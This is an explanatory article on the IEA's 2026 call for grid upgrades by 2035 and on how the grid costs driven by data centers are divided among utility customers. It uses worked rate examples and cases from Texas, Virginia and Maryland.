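# The IEA's call for grid upgrades by 2035 and who pays for data center grid costs

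## How electricity grids are built and paid for

An electricity grid is the network of lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from power plants to homes and businesses. Customers pay for the grid through their electricity bills, on top of what they pay for the power itself. Data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and other online services, are now among the largest customers on many grids, and regulators have to decide how much of the cost of enlarging the grid data centers should pay. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook of 19 November 2026 called for major grid upgrades by 2035. According to press reports, it also warned that grid costs driven by data centers could fall on consumers and local communities.

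The IEA is an intergovernmental body that collects energy data and advises governments on energy policy. Its *World Energy Investment 2026* lists 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of western Europe, with China and India among a looser group of associates. National and state regulators, not the IEA, have the power to set electricity prices and order companies to build lines.

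### From power plant to customer

Transformers at a power plant raise the voltage of the electricity before it travels, because, as the EPA, the US environmental regulator, explains, high voltage reduces the energy lost in the wires over long distances. Transmission is the long-distance part of the grid: the high-voltage lines and the substations along them. PJM's *How Transmission Works* compares it to an interstate highway, which a driver joins by an on-ramp and leaves by an off-ramp to finish the trip on local roads. (PJM operates the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC.)

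At substations, transformers bring the voltage back down, and the distribution system then delivers power to most homes and businesses. In California, according to the CPUC, the state's utility regulator, distribution lines typically run at 16,000, 12,000 or 4,000 volts, and small transformers on poles or underground lower the voltage once more before the power enters a building. Connecting a customer directly to the transmission network is uneconomical unless that customer uses a great deal of energy. Large data centers often use that much, and those that connect directly may make little or no use of the local lines that serve households.

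Most of the grid's mileage is in distribution. The US has hundreds of thousands of miles of high-voltage line and millions of miles of low-voltage line, according to *Electricity in the US*, a primer from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency.

### Why peak demand sets the size of the grid

Grid planning uses two units that are easy to confuse. The megawatt (MW) measures how much power a customer draws at a given moment. The kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on most household bills, measures how much energy the customer uses over time. A customer that draws one kilowatt, a thousandth of a megawatt, for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour.

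Engineers size lines and transformers mainly for peak demand, the highest power draw in a period, rather than for yearly consumption, because equipment that carries more than its rating overheats. Suppose two factories each use 8,760 megawatt-hours a year. If one draws 1 MW in every hour and the other draws 4 MW for a quarter of the hours, the second needs equipment with four times the capacity, which sits idle the rest of the year.

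Shared grid equipment must be able to carry the highest combined draw of everyone connected to it. A customer adds little to that peak by running its machines at three in the morning, but may add its full draw by running them on a hot afternoon. US demand is usually highest in the afternoon and early evening, according to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*.

AI data centers are large by this measure. A single site can draw 100 MW, and developers are now building campuses of 1,000 MW or more. *Potomac Electric Power Company (Pepco)*, a guide from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for household customers, uses the example of a household that consumes 900 kWh a month, an average draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 MW equals the average draw of about 81,000 homes, or all the homes in a city of perhaps 200,000 people. A 1,000 MW campus would draw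 more than all 582,000 of Pepco's Maryland customers if each used 900 kWh a month.

Such comparisons, which are common in news reports, overstate the data center's contribution to peak demand. Homes use much more power than their average on a hot evening, while a data center's use is fairly steady. If each home drew 3 kW at the peak, a 100 MW data center would draw as much as about 33,000 homes.

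### Regulated monopolies and their regulators

If a second grid company strung wires down a street that already had them, customers would pay for two sets of poles when one would do. Governments therefore usually give a single company the right to run the grid in an area and, in exchange, control what it charges. Many firms, however, can compete to generate and sell power over the same wires. Each German grid area had one local grid in 2024, but according to an August 2026 price analysis by BDEW (2026), the German energy industry association, more than 20 suppliers competed for customers in 95 percent of those areas.

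Some places have vertically integrated utilities, which Resources for the Future's *Electricity 101* describes as owning both the power plants and the lines and controlling every stage of production in their territory. Where these utilities operate, as in much of the US South and West, one regulator may set a single price for generation and the grid.

In the United States, federal and state regulators share the power to set grid prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates rates for transmission across state lines and for wholesale power sales (Congressional Research Service, 2025). State commissions set the rates for distribution. Grid operators such as PJM direct the flow of power and plan new transmission lines, which other companies own. PJM also runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Data centers have affected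 prices in that auction, but its cost is a generation cost, which is passed on to customers separately from the cost of wires.

A local regulator therefore controls less of an electric bill than customers may think. Washington, DC's Public Service Commission (DCPSC) says in *Understanding Your Electric Bill* that it is responsible for about 27 percent of a standard bill. Regional supply prices and legislative mandates account for the rest.

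European countries have national regulators. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, approves how much grid companies may collect and caps the prices suppliers charge households on default tariffs. In Ofgem's *Energy price cap (default tariff) update from 1 October 2026* (2026), the cap for a typical household paying by direct debit is £1,723 a year for gas and electricity together. Network costs make up 24 percent of that amount.

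US distribution prices usually change through a rate case, a formal proceeding in which the company asks for more money and other parties contest the request. In its latest case, Pepco asked Maryland's commission for a $120 million increase, while the Office of People's Counsel recommended $14.8 million. On 28 August 2026 the commission allowed roughly $51 million, which it expected to add about $3.94 a month to the average household bill.

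### What a $100 million substation costs customers

In a rate case the commission first settles the revenue requirement, the yearly sum that the company may collect from its customers. The standard formula is:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × undepreciated investment)

Jamison's *Rate of Return* defines operating costs as the costs of labor, supplies and other things that the company uses up within a year. Depreciation spreads the price of long-lived equipment over the years it takes to wear out. The allowed return pays the lenders and shareholders who financed that equipment, and it applies only to the part of the investment that customers have not yet paid back through depreciation.

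A $100 million substation shows how the parts add up. US regulators allowed electric utilities an average return on equity (the shareholders' profit on the money they have put in) of 9.84 percent in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). If shareholders provide half of the money and lenders provide the other half at 5 percent interest, the blended return is 7.42 percent. The other assumptions in the table are round numbers for illustration.

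| Part of the formula | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 2% of the purchase price | $2.0 million |
| Depreciation | Equal parts over 40 years | $2.5 million |
| Taxes | 1% property tax, plus 21% federal income tax on the shareholders' profit | $2.3 million |
| Allowed return | 7.42% of $100 million | $7.4 million |
| Total | | $14.2 million |

Customers therefore pay about $14 million in the first year for a substation that cost $100 million. Spread evenly over a million customers, that is roughly $1.20 a month each. The return is the largest item. It shrinks as depreciation reduces the balance, but over the full 40 years it still totals about $152 million before inflation, more than the substation cost to build.

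Delmarva Power's *Delaware's Energy Problem* (2026) states that the utility passes the cost of purchased power on to its customers without profit. A utility like this earns its profit from its investment in the grid, so it has a reason to build more. Regulators are supposed to guard against unnecessary building. The Institute of Public Utilities (2017) describes a utility's return as authorized but not guaranteed, and a commission can disallow spending that it judges imprudent. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission describes its task as balancing the company's opportunity to earn a fair return with the customers' interest in a reasonable rate.

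The second is that the payments last for decades. If the substation served one large customer and that customer closed after ten years, the utility would not yet have recovered $75 million of its investment. This is called a stranded cost, and the remaining customers pay it unless a contract or a regulator assigns it to someone else.

### Connection charges, network charges and cost causation

A grid company can recover the cost of new equipment through two kinds of charge. A new customer pays a connection charge for the equipment that joins it to the grid, such as the line from the nearest substation to its property. All customers pay a recurring network charge for the shared grid.

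The choice between the two changes everyone else's bill, because regulators do not let a company earn a return on money a customer has already paid. The formula in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Rate of Return* subtracts such payments, called "contributions in aid of construction", from the investment on which the company earns its return. If a data center paid $40 million of the substation's $100 million cost in advance, the company would recover depreciation and a return on only the remaining $60 million. On the assumptions above, the first-year cost to customers would fall from $14.2 million to about $9.7 million.

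Regulators divide costs between the two charges using a principle called cost causation, which holds that whoever causes a cost should pay it. This is simple to apply to a line that serves one customer, but much harder to apply to a network upgrade, which reinforces the shared grid. A data center's application may be the reason the company replaces a transformer this year, but the old one might have needed replacement in five years anyway, and the new one will also serve nearby homes. Deciding how much of the cost the data center caused takes judgment, and much of the dispute over data centers and grid costs is about how to make that judgment.

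For the shared grid, regulators apply the principle to customer classes, such as households, shops and heavy industry. They divide the revenue requirement among the classes by a rule known as cost allocation. Large industrial customers take power at higher voltages and so need less of the distribution system, which is the main reason EIA gives for their lower prices. In 2025 US households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kWh, commercial customers 13.41 cents and industrial customers 8.62 cents. These prices include generation, and a class's low price is not in itself evidence that another class is subsidizing it.

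### What a household bill contains

The table below divides two household bills into generation, grid, and taxes and public programs. The American bill is for a household that uses 900 kWh a month at Pepco's Maryland rates for October and November 2026, as listed by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. It comes to about $202 before taxes. The German figures are BDEW's 2026 averages for new household contracts, at 37.0 euro cents per kWh.

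| Part of the bill | Pepco, Maryland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (in Germany, including the supplier's selling costs) | 56% | 41% |
| Grid | 34% (distribution 25%, transmission 9%) | 25% |
| Taxes, levies and public programs | 9%, for energy efficiency; taxes not included | 34% |

The proportions vary considerably between companies. NYSEG's *Understanding electric bill charges* (2026), from a utility in New York State, breaks down a January 2026 bill of $192.03. Supply came to $84.36, while the utility's own charges and a separate charge for storm repairs together came to $84.38.

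The labels on a bill can also misrepresent which charges are grid costs. Pepco's Maryland rates list transmission with generation under "total supply cost", so a household that reads only the headings would think the grid's share is 25 percent when it is 34. In Germany, a government subsidy currently lowers the transmission part of the network charge, which moves some of the cost from bills to the public budget. Two German levies also cover grid-related costs. One pays for connecting offshore wind farms, and the other largely makes up for reduced network charges elsewhere. With these levies included, the grid accounts for about 32 percent of the German bill.

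## What the IEA says grids need by 2035

The *World Energy Outlook* is the IEA's yearly study of how the world's energy system may change. The 2026 edition appeared during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a main shipping route for oil and gas. Many countries have responded by switching cars, heating and factories to electricity so that they need less imported fuel, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief. Each switch adds to the load on the grid. *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026) summarizes the Outlook as finding that electricity demand is surging and grids are struggling to keep pace.

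The IEA calls for major upgrades to both transmission and distribution by 2035. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency described the growth of AI hardware as a considerable strain on grids and on the supply of electrical equipment, and urged more investment in grids. Neither Kitson nor O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, gives the Outlook's 2035 projections for line lengths or yearly spending. The IEA quantified the need up to 2030 in an earlier report, from February 2026.

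The reported warning about costs to consumers and local communities has weaker support than the call for investment. Kitson and O'Sullivan both summarize what the Outlook says about data centers, but neither mentions the warning. It is safer to treat it as a reported remark than as a quotation from the Outlook. The IEA had already noted growing social concerns around AI and data centers in a news release earlier in the year, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026).

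### Scenarios and forecasts

Most of the Outlook's figures come from a scenario, which describes how energy use would develop if governments followed certain policies. The IEA does not claim that governments will follow them, so these figures are not forecasts of what will happen.

Evans describes three main scenarios, which the IEA also used in the 2025 edition. The table lists them with that edition's figures for growth in electricity demand to 2035, as reported in Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025).

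| Scenario | What the IEA assumes | Growth in electricity demand to 2035 (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Only policies already in law or in force | About 40% |
| Stated Policies | Also policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force | About 40% |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Whatever would bring global warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 | More than 50% |

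The net-zero scenario works backward from its target to estimate what reaching it would take, while the other two project forward from policy. According to Evans, the main scenarios changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions, despite the Hormuz crisis.

The two forward-looking scenarios assume different policies but show nearly the same growth in electricity demand. Even with only the policies already in law, demand rises about 40 percent by 2035, or roughly 3.4 percent a year. The case for larger grids therefore depends much less on climate policy than it may seem, although the net-zero scenario requires even more electricity.

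### Spending and connection queues

The IEA's February report, *Electricity 2026*, forecasts electricity use from 2026 to 2030, a period of five years instead of the previous three. The agency expects world electricity use to rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) That is an increase of about 3.6 percent a year, around 50 percent faster than the average of the previous decade.

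Keisuke Sadamori, the IEA's director of energy markets and security, said in the agency's release *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* that meeting rising electricity demand would require yearly grid investment to increase by 50 percent by 2030. Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall* puts current investment at about $400 billion a year, so the target is about $600 billion.

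Customers would pay for the extra $200 billion over decades. The first-year charge for the American substation in the previous section was about $14 for every $100 invested. At that rate, the extra investment would add about $28 billion to the world's grid charges in the first year. That is less than a tenth of a US cent per kWh when spread over all the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030.

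But after ten years of extra spending at that rate, customers would be paying for ten years' worth of equipment at the same time, and the yearly cost would be roughly nine times as high. This estimate is rough because interest rates, taxes and allowed profits vary widely between countries. It is also an average, and customers in places that build a lot would pay much more than those in places that build little.

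Energize also reported that more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects were waiting in connection queues worldwide (1 GW is 1,000 MW). This total does not measure demand, because the queues can include power plants and batteries as well as large customers. It also includes projects that developers later abandon and duplicate applications for the same project in different places. It is still evidence of a real delay. Power Magazine's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces*, on the 2025 Outlook, described a widening gap between how fast new generation is built and how ready grids are to carry its power.

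Besides grid construction, the IEA's Sadamori called for more flexibility, meaning the ability to shift supply or demand at short notice, and for attention to security and resilience. The release cites strong growth in large batteries in California, Texas, Germany, South Australia and the United Kingdom. A battery on the customers' side of a busy line can charge at night and discharge at the evening peak, which reduces the most power the line has to carry. Customers can have a similar effect by using less power at the peak.

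### How much power data centers are expected to use

*AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026), a September 2026 article from the UN's news service carried by Global Issues, cites IEA figures of 485 TWh for data centers in 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030. The November Outlook puts the 2030 figure slightly higher, at about 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the higher figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, so it too depends on what governments do.

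A thousand terawatt-hours is about 3 percent of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. It equals a constant draw of about 114 GW. AI accounts for much of the growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that consumption will triple at data centers focused on AI and roughly double across all data centers.

The capacity of new data centers matters more to grid planners than their yearly consumption. O'Sullivan, whose article appears to be a translation of one in the Italian magazine *Panorama*, writes that 120 GW of new data center capacity is expected by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of which would power servers designed for AI.

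Running at full power all year, 120 GW of data centers would use about 1,050 TWh, twice the expected increase in consumption of around 500 TWh. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since a data center that opens in late 2030 uses little electricity that year. Data centers also tend to draw less than their maximum power, but a grid company that has agreed to supply the maximum must be able to deliver it. The grid capacity that data centers require may therefore grow faster than their energy use suggests.

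The new capacity is also concentrated. O'Sullivan reports, from the IEA's satellite measurements, that 93 large AI data centers under construction will need around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each. Their total demand would be about the same as Great Britain's peak demand. If developers finish all of them by 2030, the sites will make up about 40 percent of the world's new data center capacity. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *World Energy Outlook 2025*, notes that the IEA expected the doubling of data center demand to occur only in the United States, China and the European Union.

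Within those countries, the growth is concentrated in a few areas. O'Sullivan writes that in several major markets, announced data centers would use more power than the whole local system does at its peak. The world average of 3 percent is of little use to grid companies there.

### What else drives grid spending

The IEA's 50 percent increase in investment covers every reason for building grids and does not include a separate share for data centers, but their share of the growth in electricity use can be estimated. The IEA forecasts that world consumption will rise by 5,400 TWh between 2025 and 2030. If data centers go from 485 to 950 TWh, they account for about 9 percent of that increase. With the Outlook's newer figure of 1,000 TWh, the share is closer to 10 percent.

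Other uses of electricity make up the remaining nine-tenths. The IEA's mid-year update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, lists industry, household appliances, cooling and electric vehicles alongside data centers as the sources of growth in 2026. It also says the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets, raising the cost of generating power in many regions. A household whose bill rose in 2026 may therefore be paying for expensive gas rather than new wires, or for both.

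Air conditioning strains the grid more than its yearly consumption suggests, because people switch it on during the same hot hours. IIR reports that the IEA's 2025 edition projected a 40 percent increase in peak demand, mainly because of cooling. Evans reports that in the 2026 edition, cooling accounts for 40 percent of the growth expected over the next decade in "useful energy", the heat, cold, motion and light that people get from the energy they buy.

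Electric vehicles mostly charge at homes and workplaces, so they add load to distribution lines and neighborhood transformers. Drivers can reduce the effect by charging overnight. A large factory, like a large data center, may need its own substation. Wind and solar farms are often far from cities, so they need long transmission lines that a gas plant near a city would not.

Old equipment, such as a transformer at the end of its life, has to be replaced even if electricity demand doesn't grow. Data centers' 9 or 10 percent share of demand growth therefore translates into a smaller share of total grid investment, assuming they cost as much to serve as other customers do.

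The proportions can be reversed locally. Where demand from homes and shops is flat and a 500 MW data center applies for a connection, the data center may be the reason for nearly all the new transmission in the area. This affects who pays, because regulators set grid charges company by company, so a customer's bill doesn't depend on the world average.

### Why grids take longer to build than data centers

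A developer can build a data center in two or three years. According to O'Sullivan, a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long, and a plan to expand a whole grid can take 10 to 15 years. In September, the UN Economic Commission for Europe also warned that developers in many regions are building data centers much faster than grid companies can build the networks to supply them, Global Issues reports.

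A line usually takes so long because it crosses many properties and often several local jurisdictions. Before the grid company can start building, it has to study the effect on the rest of the network, choose a route, get permits and land rights, and answer objections. A data center, by contrast, occupies one site, which the developer owns or leases.

Equipment is the other cause of delay. O'Sullivan writes that manufacturers used to deliver power transformers in 6 to 12 months but now need 24 to 48, and that the highest-rated models can take up to five years. Order books are also full for cables and switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects parts of the grid. Copper is scarce, and manufacturers did not build their factories for such a sudden jump in orders. O'Sullivan does not attribute these waiting times to the IEA, although Kitson confirms that the agency sees a strain on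 equipment supply.

Suppose a developer applies for a grid connection in January 2027 and finishes the data center by the end of 2029. If the grid company starts work on a new substation at once and needs five years, the substation will be ready in January 2032, and the data center will stand idle for two years. To be ready on time, the company would have had to start in early 2025, two years before the developer applied.

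A lack of money is not what is delaying data centers. Global Issues puts worldwide investment in data center infrastructure at around $800 billion in 2026, about twice the world's annual spending on electricity grids when the IEA published its February report. Some developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. O'Sullivan says Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google have all arranged to do this.

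### Are the forecasts too high?

There are good reasons to doubt the largest forecasts of data center demand. Where the announced data centers would draw more power than the area's current peak demand, developers will probably not build all of them. More efficient chips could reduce AI's power needs, and investors could lose confidence in AI. Utilities that earn a return on what they build have a reason to accept high forecasts.

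The IEA's report on AI and energy says that bottlenecks are making faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment and a surge in planned projects. It says demand could be higher after 2030 if manufacturers relieve the shortages of energy equipment and chips and if people take up uses of AI that need a lot of power.

The demand forecast therefore depends partly on how quickly grids can connect data centers. Data centers could use less power in 2030 than the IEA expects because AI needed less than people thought, or because they were still waiting for a connection. Lower use would be a reason to build less only if AI needed less power.

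An error in the forecast for data centers would change the forecast of global electricity demand very little. The table shows the IEA's forecast of total demand with only data center growth, rounded to 500 TWh, reduced.

| Growth in data center use, 2025 to 2030 | World electricity use in 2030 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 TWh, as the IEA expects | 33,600 TWh | 3.6% |
| Half of that | 33,350 TWh | 3.4% |
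| None | 33,100 TWh | 3.3% |

Even if data centers didn't grow, electricity demand would rise much faster than it did in the previous decade. To reject the IEA's general case for grid investment, a critic would also have to show that the forecasts for industry, cooling and vehicles are wrong.

A country may need more grid overall and still build a substation in the wrong place, or build one where a battery or a more flexible customer would have been cheaper. A regulator asked to approve a project for one cluster of data centers therefore needs evidence about that cluster, because the IEA's totals do not show whether a particular line or substation is necessary.

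Global electricity use will nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, so other customers may eventually use a line that its first customer did not need. But someone has to pay for the line until then. On the assumptions in the previous section, a $100 million substation that goes unused for its first five years costs customers about $69 million over that period.

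Building too late also harms different people than building too early. If a connection comes late, the developer has an expensive building that earns nothing, and the area waits for jobs and tax revenue. But if a data center never opens, the grid company's other customers may have to pay for the equipment built to serve it. Developers therefore have good reason to push for early construction, while households have good reason to ask that the developer first sign a contract to pay for it.

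## How a data center can raise or lower other customers' grid charges

Most of a grid's costs are fixed once the grid company has built it, so a large new customer such as a data center can lower other customers' charges by paying part of those costs. But it may also need network upgrades, which push those charges up. The net effect depends on the cost of the upgrades and the rule for dividing total costs among customers.

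### Dividing costs by share of peak demand

Peak demand largely determines how big a grid must be, so regulators often use it to divide the grid's cost among customers. The usual measure is the coincident peak, which is how much a customer class draws when demand on the whole grid is highest. If the grid peaks at five in the afternoon, a bakery whose ovens run before dawn pays for the little it draws at five rather than for its own maximum.

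A hypothetical grid costs $1,000 million a year and serves a peak of 5,000 MW. Households draw 4,000 MW of that peak and businesses draw the rest, so households pay 80 percent of the cost, or $800 million a year. A data center then joins and draws a steady 1,000 MW, which raises the peak to 6,000 MW and lowers the households' share to two-thirds.

| What happens | Yearly cost of the grid | Peak demand | Households pay |
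|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 5,000 MW | $800 million |
| It joins and needs no upgrades | $1,000 million | 6,000 MW | $667 million |
| It joins and upgrades cost $200 million a year | $1,200 million | 6,000 MW | $800 million |
| It joins and upgrades cost $400 million a year | $1,400 million | 6,000 MW | $933 million |
| The company spends the $400 million a year but the data center never comes | $1,400 million | 5,000 MW | $1,120 million |

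The upgrade figures are yearly charges, not purchase prices. A charge of $200 million a year pays for about $1.4 billion of lines and substations, using the earlier assumptions for the $100 million substation.

### The break-even rule

Let C be the yearly cost of the grid and P its peak demand. The newcomer adds ΔC to the cost and ΔP to the peak. Each megawatt cost C/P before and costs (C + ΔC)/(P + ΔP) afterward, so existing customers pay more when:

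(C + ΔC)/(P + ΔP) > C/P

Multiplying both sides by P(P + ΔP) and subtracting the term PC from each leaves PΔC > CΔP. Dividing by PΔP gives:

ΔC/ΔP > C/P

Other customers pay more if, and only if, the grid's cost per added megawatt is higher than the existing average. In the example, that average is $200,000 a year. Upgrades costing $200 million a year for 1,000 MW match it, so other customers' charges stay the same. If the upgrades cost $400 million a year, each added megawatt costs $400,000 and other customers' charges rise.

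Calculating from the data center's own bill gives the same result. When it adds $400 million to the cost, it pays a sixth of the $1,400 million total, or about $233 million. Other customers cover the remaining $167 million of the added cost, with households paying $133 million and businesses $33 million.

New capacity often costs more than the average, which includes equipment that the company bought decades ago at lower prices and has largely depreciated. The main exception is when the grid has spare capacity. For example, a data center that takes over the connection of a closed steel mill may need hardly any new equipment. Two data centers on the same grid can also affect charges differently if the first fits into the spare capacity and the second needs a new line.

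Texas will be a large test of the rule. NRG (2025), which owns power plants and electricity retailers in the state, told the utility commission that transmission on the main Texas grid costs $5.4 billion a year, or $68.55 per kilowatt of peak demand. Two groups of planned high-voltage lines would cost about $32 billion to build. NRG estimated that they would add more than $5 billion a year to customers' charges, while Bennett and Piracci (2026) put the increase at more than $3 billion.

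At the current average cost, the lines would have to bring in roughly 44,000 to 73,000 MW of new peak demand to avoid raising existing customers' grid charges. Peak demand from all customers is now about 79,000 MW. Growth on that scale is possible. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) reports connection requests for more than 474,000 MW, about 90 percent of them from data centers, though many of those projects may never connect. Some of the planned lines would also relieve congestion, which can lower what customers pay for the power itself.

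### Which peak hours count

A regulator can count the single highest peak of the year, the peaks of the four summer months or the peaks of all twelve months. To compare these methods, suppose households in the example draw 4,000 MW at the peak of the hottest month, 3,600 MW at the peaks of the other three summer months and 2,650 MW at the peaks of the remaining eight months. Businesses and the data center each draw 1,000 MW all year, and the grid costs $1,400 million a year, including upgrades.

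| Peaks counted | Households pay if the data center runs normally | Households pay if it shuts off at every counted peak |
|---|---|---|
| One | $933 million | $1,120 million |
| Four | $909 million | $1,102 million |
| Twelve | $840 million | $1,050 million |

Households pay less when charges are based on peak demand in more months, because their demand drops outside summer while the data center's stays steady. Existing businesses, whose demand is also steady, pay $280 million with twelve monthly peaks rather than $233 million with one. Counting the winter months would help households less where people heat their homes with electricity.

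The data center can change the result far more by shutting off at the right moment. If only one peak counts, it can avoid its entire share of the shared grid costs by shutting off for a single hour. Households then pay $1,120 million, the same as if the data center had never connected, although it uses the upgraded lines for the rest of the year. Charges based on twelve peaks are harder to avoid. If the data center shut off only at the four summer peaks, it would still pay for the other eight, and households would pay $900 million.

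Large customers in Texas do this routinely. The state uses a method called 4CP, for four coincident peaks, which counts demand in one 15-minute interval each month from June to September. NRG describes three steps for dividing transmission costs. The state first divides the total among local distribution companies according to their demand in those intervals. Each investor-owned company then divides its share among customer classes in the same way. Finally, the largest customers pay according to their own draw in the four intervals, but households pay a flat amount per kWh, so a household that turns off its air conditioner at the peak saves almost nothing on transmission.

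NRG calculates that a 500 MW customer could save about $20 million to $43 million a year by drawing no grid power during the four 15-minute intervals. The intervals total one hour, so the customer saves at least $40,000 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't draw. NRG gives a quarter of that figure because it treats each interval as an hour. In practice, a customer has to cut its draw more often, because nobody knows in advance which interval will be the month's highest. Even so, the number of large customers responding to the charge rose from 418 in 2022 to 1,080 in 2024.

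NRG also compared electricity use with transmission costs in the territory of CenterPoint, the Houston utility. In 2023 households there used 32 percent of the electricity but bore 49 percent of the transmission costs, while the largest customers used 31 percent and bore 18 percent. Avoidance does not explain the whole gap, because households use a lot of power on hot afternoons, and any method that counts summer peaks will assign them a larger share of the costs than their share of yearly consumption. NRG sells power to households, so it has an interest in the outcome.

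William Hogan and Susan Pope, in a 2017 study that NRG and another power company supported, concluded that cutting demand at the four peaks produced "only a reallocation of the costs to other customers". That is true of lines that already exist, but a customer who reliably stays off the grid at the peak can save everyone money if the grid company builds less as a result.

The staff of the Texas commission doubted that this happens with the largest customers. According to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), a law firm's summary of the staff's draft report, even a customer that can stop drawing power completely at the peaks will probably need substantial upgrades, because the lines around it have to carry its full draw at all other times.

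The four intervals are also often the wrong time to cut demand. In its *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026), ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, reports a consultant's finding that 4CP drives most of the demand reduction in its region but misses the highest peaks in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Power is scarcest at these peaks, which typically come in the evening as solar output fades.

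The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Staff's Response to the 2024 State of the Market Report* includes a recommendation to abandon 4CP that, judging by its number, has been open since 2015. Data centers have made the matter urgent. Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chairman, said in E&E News' *Texas may overhaul power market to handle data center boom* that most of the new construction is for large industrial and data center customers, and that small businesses and households should not have to pay for it.

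The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), proposed in July, would count twelve monthly peaks and measure each over 30 minutes. It would add a minimum demand charge that large customers could not avoid by shutting off. State law requires the commission to change its rules by 31 December 2026.

Counting more peaks would by itself do little for a household. *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates*, from a group of Texas electricity retailers called REPAIR, uses the commission staff's analysis to estimate the effect. Counting twelve peaks instead of four would save a household $16.73 a year, while counting six would cost it $4.82 more. The change would also weaken one of large customers' main reasons to be flexible.

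### Network upgrades charged to everyone

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School make the best-known case that costs are shifting to the public in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), for which they reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on electricity rates for data centers. They argue that utilities want to attract data centers because building for them is profitable, and that existing rules let utilities recover the cost from customers who have no other supplier. Much of the paper deals with power plants and power prices, but several of the mechanisms it describes, including peak avoidance, involve the grid.

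The simplest way a data center can raise other customers' grid charges is for the utility to follow its usual practice and add the network upgrades to the charges that everyone pays. In July 2024 Virginia's largest utility applied to build a $23 million project to serve a new data center. The regulator's staff found that without the data center the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". The utility planned to recover the cost through its general transmission charge, about half of which households pay.

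Texas officials call the line and substation equipment that connect a customer to the grid the "driveway" and the wider network the "highway." K&L Gates reports that the commission's staff liked the idea of charging large customers for highway costs too, but expected it to be hard to determine which customer had caused them.

Masum notes that the Texas proposals would make data centers pay for their own connections to the grid but leave open who pays directly for upgrades to the wider transmission network. The commission has asked for comments on whether a customer's connection costs should include upgrades that a planning study recommends for that customer.

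In the example, the data center could protect other customers without paying for the whole upgrade in advance. If it paid $200 million of the $400 million yearly upgrade cost directly, the shared total would be $1,200 million, and households would still pay $800 million. The data center would pay $400 million in all, including $200 million for its one-sixth share of the shared total.

### Allocation formulas that lag behind demand

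A coincident-peak method protects households only if the regulator measures the peaks again after the data center arrives. Many regulators set each customer class's share of grid costs in a rate case and don't change it until the next one, which may be years away.

If the households' share stays at 80 percent in the $400 million case, they pay $1,120 million a year instead of $933 million. Over three years the delay costs them $560 million. Much of the benefit goes to existing businesses. Their class still pays 20 percent, or $280 million, but the data center now pays part of that. The price per megawatt in that class falls from $200,000 to $140,000, even though the grid has become more expensive.

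The Texas commission's staff found this kind of shift in Texas, according to K&L Gates. The largest customers' demand had grown much faster than other classes' demand while the percentages stayed fixed. Smart meters now make it practical to update the percentages every year, and the July proposal would require those updates.

Martin and Peskoe criticize Maryland and Virginia for similar reasons. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66 percent of their transmission costs to households, and the larger of Virginia's two such utilities assigns them more than half. Both states share the cost of a $5 billion package of lines, which PJM approved in December 2023 partly because of data center growth in Virginia.

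Households can pay a high percentage of the costs without subsidizing a data center. In the example, two-thirds is their correct share after the data center joins. Martin and Peskoe also accept that new regional lines make the grid more reliable for everyone. Their objection is stronger where a formula dates from before the growth in data centers, or where it splits costs according to yearly consumption regardless of why the utility needed the line.

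### Confidential discount contracts

Some large customers negotiate their own price with the utility instead of paying the standard rate. If the price is too low, the utility can ask to recover the difference from its other customers in the next rate case. Suppose the data center in the $400 million case negotiates to pay $100 million a year instead of $233 million. Other customers then have to pay $1,300 million, of which households pay 80 percent, or $1,040 million.

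Martin and Peskoe examined 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Utilities usually ask to keep the terms secret and commissions usually agree, so outsiders cannot check whether the price covers the cost. Few consumer groups take part, because a case about another customer's contract seems to have little to do with consumers' bills.

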